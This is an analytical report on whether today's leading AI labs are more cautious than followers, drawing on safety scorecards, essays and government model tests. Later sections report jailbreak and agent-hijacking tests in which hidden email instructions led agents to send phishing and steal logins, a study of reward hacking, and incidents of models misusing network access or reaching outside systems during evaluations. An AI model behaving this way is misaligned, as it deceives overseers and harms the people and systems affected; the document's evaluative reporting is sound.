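# Are today's leading AI labs more cautious than the developers who will follow them, and should they set the pace?

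## The argument and the three claims inside it

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on the prospect of AI systems designing their own successors. Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing the technology down to gain time would probably be a good thing if anyone could do it effectively. But they warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically." They thought a pause by one company alone would change who is in front and accomplish much less than a joint one.

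The warning condenses an argument common among people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. A few companies, often called frontier labs, train models at or near the highest capability available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually count as the leaders. According to the argument, the people who run these companies take the danger of catastrophe more seriously than whoever would replace them, so anyone who slows them down may hand the lead to someone worse. Three claims sit inside it:

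- Claim A: today's leaders are more cautious than their rivals.
- Claim B: caution will fall later, as competition tightens and more money depends on the outcome.
- Claim C: present developers should therefore keep the lead and set the pace.

Caution means a willingness to give up speed, revenue or capability in order to lower the risk of serious harm.

### What a slowdown would slow

Developers build a large model in stages. Pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, gives the model its basic abilities by training it on a very large dataset. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. A developer can slow either stage, or complete both and hold back the finished model.

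Some developers release open weights, meaning they publish a model's trained parameters. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when a model has them.

AI systems now do part of this work. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The end point, called recursive self-improvement, is a system that designs and develops its successor without human help. Favaro and Clark say that nobody has reached it and that it may never come. If each model speeds up work on the next, the leading company may pull away without any extra effort, and it could lose more ground by pausing for a few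 months than it would have five years ago.

### Where the argument comes from

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave an influential early statement of the argument in August 2022. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander (2022) set out to explain why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies the way climate activists treat oil companies. He answered that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies most capable of feeling shame. At the time he counted DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among these, because all three had safety as part of their culture and listened to safety advocates. If they slowed down, he argued, the lead would pass to the companies just behind them, and he named Facebook and Salesforce.

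Alexander asked whether we would rather have superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He admitted that he had made the numbers up, and that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060. In that case, thirty more years of safety research might produce methods so good that even sceptics would use them.

Alexander states claims A and C explicitly in his post. Claim B appears only in asides, where he wrote that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its autonomy and that Anthropic would probably abandon its founding purpose eventually.

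In December of that year, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collected the reasons people had given her for leaving AI progress alone, in order to dispute them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Two of them restated Alexander's case. One was that attempts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States while others went fast. The other was that criticism would discourage the most careful companies and reckless ones would build advanced AI first. Grace thought the first-pass answer to whether to slow AI should be a strong "probably".

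Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, commented on a draft of Grace's essay and was less persuaded. He wrote that strategies for slowing AI "are likely to disproportionately penalize safety-conscious actors". In his example, the public demands limits on computing power for companies building artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The limits might apply to the companies that have AGI safety teams but not to those that scoff at the idea of AGI and say they are only building powerful tools. This is as much a problem of drafting as of principle, since a rule covering every training run above a certain size would apply to both.

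The worry has since widened beyond careless companies. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists several ways restraint could do net harm. It could cede ground to authoritarian regimes or, if countries restrain AI jointly, concentrate power in whoever runs the arrangement. It could also build up an "overhang", a store of unused potential that arrives all at once when the restraint ends. The fear of authoritarian regimes is partly about what a winner would do with powerful AI, since a government could take great care to prevent accidents while building it and still use it to oppress people.

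By June 2026, Anthropic was making a case that outsiders had made on its behalf four years earlier. It also said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark write that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead.

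Anthropic also stands to gain from the conclusion. Scientific American reported that the statement came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and sceptics could read it as business strategy. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Alexander had made much the same case from outside the companies, but a leading lab's own word is poor evidence for claim A.

### How the claims come apart

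Claim A compares different companies at one moment, while Claim B compares companies with themselves over time. Either can be true without the other, and they can work against each other.

Suppose the leading labs are more cautious today, but commercial pressure erodes their caution fastest because they have the largest bills. The gap in claim A then closes, and protecting their lead protects a disappearing advantage. If the pressure affects all developers equally, the gap remains, but everyone becomes less cautious. If there is no gap today and caution is falling across the industry, it hardly matters who leads, and the sensible response is to write binding rules early, while companies will still accept them.

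The pressure is easy to document. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined expected spending on data centres, chips and computing power at $1.3 trillion through 2030, while revenue growth is slowing. Claim B is that such pressure lowers caution, but the spending figures alone can't establish whether it does.

Claim C does not follow even if A and B are both true. Alexander's choice of dates shows why. Say the leader would reach a dangerous level of capability at date T, and that if the leader gave up the race a follower would get there d years later. Write R for the risk of catastrophe when a given developer arrives first on a given date. Giving up the lead makes things worse only if

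R(follower, T + d) > R(leader, T).

Claim A supports a different inequality, R(follower, T) > R(leader, T), with the same date on both sides. In the extra d years, researchers could find better safety methods and governments could impose them, and both could lower the follower's risk. Alexander leaned towards the leader when the gap was four years, but was no longer sure when it was thirty. So the conclusion needs a premise about how quickly rivals would catch up.

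The size of the existing lead matters for the same reason. A company twelve months ahead of its nearest rival could stop for three and still be nine months ahead, provided the rival did not speed up. The argument therefore applies only to slowdowns long enough to use up the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a short delay on 30 November 2026. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The argument has little force against a delay like this, because Anthropic could lose first place in six weeks only if a rival were already very close.

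How fast followers move depends partly on what leaders do. Followers learn from leaders' published research, and Grace lists publishing less as one way a lab could slow others down. Leaders can also provoke competition. Alexander thought the creation of OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind. To the extent that leaders' speed makes followers faster, a leader that slows down will slow them too.

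Claim C also depends on what the leader does with its lead. In the scenario Alexander found most pleasant, a single team gets clearly ahead, studies safety at its own pace and deploys nothing until it is confident. He quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, who said he had always imagined pausing as superintelligence came near so that researchers could analyse the systems in minute detail. A lead improves safety if the leader uses it this way, but does very little for safety if the leader uses it to win customers and start the next training run sooner, however worried the people in charge may be. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down alongside others, which is weaker than promising to use its own lead for safety. The November delay went somewhat further, because the company did not make it conditional on what its rivals did.

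Finally, a company can keep the lead without setting the pace, because a legislature or a treaty can decide how fast everyone may go. A rule that slows all developers together doesn't give anyone else the lead, so an argument against one company slowing down alone is not an argument against regulation, unless the regulation misses some developers, as Shah feared, or applies only in some countries. Alexander's main objection to American rules was that they would not affect China. Amodei himself now wants rules in federal law because he considers voluntary measures by individual companies insufficient.

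### Who the future developers are

People who say that future developers will be less cautious may have any of three groups in mind.

The developers who will follow may be today's leaders some years from now, such as Anthropic or OpenAI in 2030, with more investors and perhaps other executives. Claim B is about these companies, and testing it takes evidence over time. This includes changes in a company's written pledges and how much it gives up for safety now compared with its early years. Formal models of competition and the history of other industries can suggest whether caution is likely to decline.

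They may instead mean followers, which are developers already building advanced models some months behind the leaders, any of which could reach the frontier. These are the rivals in claim A. Much of the evidence about them is available today: independent scorecards of safety practice, their policies, how they release models, and how far behind they are. This evidence may not predict how they will behave later, because a company whose models cannot yet do much damage has less need for elaborate safeguards. It may adopt them once its models become dangerous, or it may equally have got used to working without them.

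Or they may mean organisations that are not yet in the field, including state projects and companies that nobody has founded. These have no conduct to examine, so the only evidence comes from earlier newcomers, theory and other industries. The record of earlier newcomers is mixed. OpenAI's founders presented their venture as a response to the dangers of AI, and Anthropic was later started by OpenAI safety researchers who billed it as the more safety-conscious alternative. On the other hand, neither xAI nor DeepSeek existed when Alexander named the companies he expected to inherit the lead, which suggests that this group is hard to forecast. One reason to expect less caution from the next entrants is that worry about superintelligence helped to motivate the founders of the early labs, whereas today the money is enough to attract people who have no such worry.

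### What counts as caution

Disputes over claim A often go nowhere because each side is measuring something different. At least five things go by the name of caution.

Evidence about beliefs is the easiest to find. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' most capable internal models could be safely released. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays the report and adds that the internal debate extends to whether to train new frontier models at all. Such fears show that staff see a danger, but we can't infer from them what the company will do, since worried employees may have no say in the decision and worried executives may press on because they expect a rival to.

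Spending covers the people, money and computing power that a company puts into safety. UA.News, citing Amodei's essay, reported that dozens of Anthropic's engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance by the end of November 2026, with more than 100 other employees to follow. These figures mean little without the size of the rest of the company, because a lab can double its safety team and still become less cautious if it triples everything else.

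Promises include safety frameworks, pledges to pause under stated conditions, and Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do. They give outsiders something to hold a company to, but the company gives up nothing when it makes them and can usually rewrite them.

Acts that require a company to give something up fit the definition of caution most closely. The six-week delay is an example, although it is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. The company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei says will recover some of the lost time but by no means all of it. An outsider also has to ask whether the company would have waited anyway, for chips or a better training method.

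How much harm a company's systems do is a poor way to compare companies, even though it is what everyone ultimately cares about. Catastrophes are rare, so a reckless developer can go for years without one. Smaller incidents are more common, but a lab with more capable models and closer monitoring may report more of them than a careless lab that has less capable models and doesn't look for incidents.

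## Independent scorecards of company safety practice

Several outside groups score developers on safety. Their results bear directly on claim A because each group asks the same questions about leaders and followers. Scorecards measure promises and published practice far better than they measure what a company gave up, so a high score is only partial evidence that a company would make a real sacrifice for safety.

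The broadest of these scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. The index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine developers: the three leaders, plus Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the European company Mistral.

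### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute's staff first gather facts about each company under 37 indicators, which they group into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- Current harms (9): results on public safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
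- Safety frameworks (4): how well the company's published policy identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk.
- Existential safety (4): strategy, monitoring and research for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): disclosure, voluntary codes, incident reporting and the company's stance on regulation.

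The summer 2026 edition uses evidence collected up to 3 June. Most of it came from public material such as research papers, policies, benchmark results, press reports and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and how they tested it. Each company also received a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom disclose, including whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

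Seven reviewers then graded the companies. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and Robert Trager, who studies the international governance of technology. Reviewers gave each company letter grades in the domains closest to their own expertise. The grading sheets describe absolute standards, so a company cannot earn an A merely by outdoing its rivals. Reviewers decide how much each factor counts within a domain, so one may treat the lack of an independent audit as decisive while another gives it little weight.

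The institute converts letter grades into numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain counts for a sixth of that score, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

### The scores and their trend

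The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, used 35 of the same indicators. The table also includes the scores the institute published in July 2025. A dash marks a company that an edition did not cover.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
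| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked first, second and third in all three editions. After the winter edition, the institute's Sabina Nong described "two clusters of companies", with these three in one and the rest in the other, The American Bazaar reported.

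The gap between the clusters has since grown from about 1.3 points to about 1.5, mainly because the followers' scores fell. From winter 2025 to summer 2026, the leaders' average slipped from 2.35 to 2.32, while the average of the five followers that appear in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84. This comparison excludes Mistral because adding a newcomer with a very low score would look like a decline.

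Most of that drop comes from xAI and DeepSeek, which each lost more than half a point. The average of Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fell only from 1.07 to 1.02. The four followers with scores in all three editions averaged 0.82, then 1.10, then 0.83, so they ended the year about where they began rather than declining steadily. Over the same year the leaders' average rose from 2.17 to 2.32, with all of the gain in the second half of 2025.

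The followers' average may also be the wrong comparison, because if the leaders slowed down, one company would catch them first, and its caution would matter more than the group's. In winter the highest-scoring follower was xAI, 0.91 points behind Google DeepMind. In summer it was Meta, 0.69 points behind. The argument for protecting the leaders has therefore weakened if Meta would replace them and strengthened if xAI would.

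### How much the method explains

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell a company that does little for safety from one that does a good deal but publishes little about it. It also has to take companies' official statements as true. These limits would be a serious problem for claim A if the leaders scored higher mostly because they disclose more. The winter edition's numerical scores for each domain allow a rough check. Without the information-sharing domain, the leaders average 2.22 and the five followers 0.96. That gap is almost exactly the same as when the domain is included, and the order of the top three does not change.

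The gap between the leaders and the other companies varies by domain. In winter it was widest in risk assessment (1.78 points) and safety frameworks (1.53), where reviewers mostly judge tests and policies that companies have chosen to publish. It was narrowest in existential safety (0.91), where no company scored well, and in current harms (0.90), which depends most on outsiders' measurements of how models behave. DeepSeek scored 1.67 for current harms, close to OpenAI's 1.77. But safety benchmarks are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, so the narrow gap in current harms does not mean that the leaders' extra testing is worthless.

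Companies also lose marks for not answering the survey. xAI answered it in every earlier edition that it took part in, but not in 2026. Its winter answers had explained who oversees whistleblowing at the company and how it protects people who come forward. Without new answers, its governance grade fell from D to F and its information-sharing grade from C to D. These two domains account for about half of its overall fall. Meta did not answer the winter survey but did answer in 2026, and its information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+. Reviewers gave other reasons for both changes, and a company that stops answering questions about safety may well have become less careful. Still, some of the movement in fourth to seventh place reflects which companies answered the survey.

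DeepSeek answered neither survey, so its fall must have another explanation. One may be the change of reviewers, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel after the winter edition and Trager joined. At most seven people grade each domain, so replacing one of them with someone who grades a full letter lower reduces the score by at least 0.14. The leaders' scores have all changed by less than that since winter. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03.

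The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators to the current-harms domain in 2026, one on serious incidents and one on military use. It says reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all sought defence partnerships. Anthropic's grade for current harms nevertheless rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers' freedom to choose weights produced another odd result on safety frameworks, where Anthropic's grade also rose from C+ to B- even though one reviewer wrote in the same edition that its retreat from a pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers credited Anthropic for detailed definitions and thresholds and for outside review, and on average they must have thought these outweighed the weaker promise.

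Three of the six followers are Chinese, which makes them hard to compare with American companies. American developers publish voluntary policies, while Chinese developers have less reason to write their own because they work under binding rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they can allow for this. It attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own safety leadership. That distinction matters for judging a company's character, but for judging which developer is likely to cause a catastrophe, legally required care counts as much as voluntary care, provided that the state enforces the law and that it covers the dangers in question. China, however, has no binding national rules on assessing the extreme risks of frontier models.

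The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies. It wrote in its July 2025 summary that it convenes the panel to improve incentives, because competition can produce a race to the bottom. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (quoted in Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing the institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. If reviewers weight all ten indicators in the indicator's domain equally, this one can change a company's total by at most 0.07.

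The reviewers' outlook could matter more. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel with these sympathies may mark everyone harshly, which would lower all the scores without changing the gap between companies. But it may also favour companies whose executives talk about extinction. The index gives companies credit for publicly acknowledging catastrophic risk, and reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for downplaying it. A reader who thinks these fears are exaggerated could fairly object that Mistral loses marks for disagreeing. Funding the institute does not seem to have earned leniency, since Musk was an early supporter and his company has an F.

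### What other scorecards add

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied whether companies kept their promises to the American government. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgements and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

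Companies that signed later scored lower. The first group averaged 69.0%, the second 44.6%, and Apple got 13.3%. The gap is weak evidence that newcomers take less care, because the later signatories include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, whose main business isn't training frontier models. A commitment to protect model weights from theft makes little sense for a company that has none of its own. Inflection signed in the first group but scored only 36.7%. Scores track membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, more closely than signing date. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. The study doesn't cover xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, so Meta is the only one of the institute's six followers it includes.

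SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, has a narrower focus on companies' published safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more credit than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy and SaferAI's July 2026 update to its ratings.

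| Developer | Safety Index, summer 2026 | Frameworks, SaferAI 2025 | White House commitments, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | not a signatory |

Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than the followers on every measure. Google DeepMind's results are more mixed. Stelling and colleagues put it just below Meta because its framework relies on discretionary phrases, such as updating something "if deemed necessary", while Meta's is more explicit about threats and monitoring. It also ranked below G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, Google DeepMind scored 12% and xAI 16%. Researchers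 who also count published safety research and model cards tend to rank Google DeepMind well above Meta.

These assessments overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and consults SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers set the grades. All of the scorers depend heavily on what companies publish. Companies can also act differently from what they promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share test results.

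Companies are now publishing less. Stanford University (2025) reported that developers averaged 40 out of 100 on a yearly measure of openness, well below the year before. The measure covers topics such as training data and environmental impact, many of which have little to do with catastrophe. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 went down. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic fewer than ten. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and the Stanford team had to draft Anthropic's and Mistral's initial reports itself. Of these four, the followers Mistral and Meta fell furthest, which fits the widening gap in the Safety Index. The fall among leaders is some evidence for claim B, but only with regard to openness, and it will make every later scorecard less reliable.

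### More cautious than rivals, or cautious enough

The scorecards support claim A in a limited form. Anthropic and OpenAI document more safety work than the companies that trail them, and so does Google DeepMind on most measures. But the best overall grade in the 2026 index is a C+. On existential safety, the domain closest to the catastrophes that motivate the argument, Anthropic and OpenAI have a D+, Google DeepMind has a D, and all six followers have an F.

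Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" for systems beyond human ability. The three scored above the rest because they had published more relevant research and supported more outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". After the winter edition, Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it jarring that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

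The Future of Life Institute reported that no company ran human uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause serious harm, on the flagship models its reviewers considered. Almost no company had a fully independent body review its safety evaluations. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said that testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. If the danger comes from a model that helps build its successor inside the company, a check before public release may come too late.

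A steady grade is not reassuring either, because the models became much more capable between editions, and the consequences of C-grade safety work can get worse even if a developer keeps its C. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the 2026 results, Russell said that companies had backed away from earlier commitments to match their safeguards to the capabilities of new systems.

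The implications of claim A depend on whether the leading labs are adequately cautious or only more cautious than their followers. Grades don't measure the probability of catastrophe, but invented numbers can illustrate the logic. Suppose that on the same date a leader would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and a follower 25%. Keeping the leader in front would then avoid five percentage points of risk but leave twenty. If giving up the lead allowed enough time for better research and regulation to bring the follower's risk below 20%, the delay would be worthwhile, even though the less cautious company arrived first. The higher the leader's own risk, the more a delay could improve on it.

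The leaders could also fix part of the shortfall themselves. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing provision in the industry on each of their criteria. Anthropic, which had the highest score of the twelve, could have added twenty points by copying other companies' existing written commitments.

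## How followers and newcomers behave, and how close they are

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all slowed down, the companies most likely to overtake them would be the ones already close behind, and the order of those companies changes fast. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI), according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). A judgment about followers in general that is based on only one of them may therefore be out of date by the next release.

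For nearly all of these developers, we know whether the company has published a safety framework and whether it signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories that make the most capable models agree to write a risk framework, test their models against it and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute checked for frameworks up to June 2026, and the European Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025.

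| Developer | Public safety framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Yes | Refused |
| Mistral | No full framework | Signed |
| DeepSeek | No | Not on the list |
| Alibaba | No | Not on the list |
| Z.ai | No | Not on the list |
| Moonshot | Not in the index | Not on the list |

Signing the Code is a poor guide to the rest of a company's conduct. Mistral signed all of it but has the lowest grade in the Safety Index. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law, yet it has the highest grade of any follower. Refusing also matters less than it seems to, because the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU.

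### xAI, Meta and Mistral

xAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that ties crossing a threshold to a decision about release. A threshold like that can record a danger without stopping anything. The company's published tests also leave out AI research and development, the skill a model would need to help build its successor. The institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, although xAI did not answer the 2026 survey and may have staff it has not described. The decision to launch Grok 4 without the test results it had promised suggests that, when a release date and a safety commitment conflicted, the date won.

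Meta is the best evidence against the idea that followers care less. Its framework now describes in more detail how it identifies risks and includes provisions on losing control of a model, and its bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) cover catastrophic risks. But the institute's reviewers thought that Meta's reasonable whistleblowing policy offered less reassurance because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other ways.

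ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed the launch of Muse by several months for extra safety and security work. If his account is right, this was longer than Anthropic's six-week delay, and Meta did it without asking anyone else to wait. But his account is the only evidence, and he gave it while arguing that the industry needs no joint slowdown. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* describes the delayed product as the Muse agent, which acts for its user. A company can keep training its next model while it delays a product launch.

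Zuckerberg argues that each lab already has good reasons to go at a safe speed on its own. Users will reject agents that don't do what they ask, and a company whose model causes harm will face heavy legal and financial consequences. In his view, a lab that thinks its model is unsafe should delay it without waiting for rivals to agree. These incentives are real, but they work best for harm that a customer notices. A user may be happy with an agent that breaks into someone else's network to finish the job, and liability does little to prevent a disaster larger than the company could pay for.

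He also said Meta would use most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Such a commitment could slow dangerous research more than a late launch would. But it is also convenient for a company with an enormous number of users, and outsiders cannot check it.

Zuckerberg is much less relaxed about delays that governments impose. *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, a blog article by the privacy-software vendor Captain Compliance, reports that he argued in an earlier post that a policy slowing American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead. He could say that a delay by Meta alone leaves other American companies moving, but if each lab should wait whenever safety requires it, several may need to wait at once, and the national lead would shrink just as it would under a government rule. The same article says that Meta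 was investigating how one of its models had reached the internet and entered another organisation's systems during a safety evaluation. Meta disclosed this itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with similar incidents.

Mistral broke its pledge to publish a safety framework. It made the pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, along with Meta, xAI, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and others, and the framework was due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework, along with a governance structure that would let outsiders see who applies it. Mistral may have a fuller framework than it has made public, because companies that sign the EU Code send their frameworks to the European regulator and need not publish all of them. The institute also found Mistral's results on safety benchmarks weak.

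### The Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked for safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published result that a reader could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

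SemiAnalysis's counting method makes the share look especially small. According to an Arabic news report, عرب 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the firm did not credit a flagship's result to smaller versions of the same model, and 116 of the 857 were research models, not products. Because companies name and count their versions differently, the firm warned against ranking them by these percentages. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, and companies may run tests they never publish.

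It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities across cyberattack, biology and loss of control. The leading American companies have published safety reports for at least some of their major launches.

The four Chinese developers also differ from one another. DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models and has internal systems for managing risk, but the document doesn't include results that readers could check. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with a technical report that placed it roughly level with the best American models on benchmarks the company had selected. It has published no comparably thorough account of its models' dangers.

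Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company security team. The Future of Life Institute found it more open than other Chinese companies about how its models misbehave. In June 2026 the Qwen team published a paper on "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the team found this to be an unavoidable result of training hard against an imperfect measure. Alibaba had commercial reasons to study the problem, since better rewards also make better coding agents, but it chose to tell its competitors that nobody had solved it.

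Z.ai has some procedures for responding to incidents and for limiting the risks of using its own models internally. On the dangers of highly advanced AI, it defers to the government, which reviewers called "complete passivity". Its record on disclosure suggests the company may have little say in these matters. Z.ai built a public ledger of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, which it said listed only those already public. According to Colville, it later took the ledger down, and its website now says that future findings will go through state databases.

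Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. On the 23rd, the American and British governments' testing institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot later released the weights anyway, under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. Moonshot could argue that the same tests put the model well behind the best American systems, so an attacker might gain little from it. But the report left little time to fix the problem before the planned release date, and the licence does not stop people who are willing to break it.

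Chinese companies operate under some rules and have made some safety promises. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments drawn up with an industry alliance, which cover testing models for weaknesses and being open about their risks. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, in its version of 14 September 2026, warns that models may acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. Worried researchers in California describe the danger in much the same terms. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capability.

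Rules on incidents are similarly limited. Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, Colville explains, but neither China nor the United States generally requires them to tell the public. Chinese labs' technical papers describe agents that misused the network access their test environments allowed and sometimes crashed internal systems. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or attacked an outside organisation. Such incidents may not have happened, or the companies may not have disclosed them, and a foreign reader can't tell which.

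### What tests of the models show

Governments have begun to test followers' models directly, which provides information the companies don't publish. Most of these tests come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When it used a common "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during a task, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those running on American frontier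 models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

Followers have improved since then, so that gap no longer settles claim A for DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model also refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. When testers tailored hijacking attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones.

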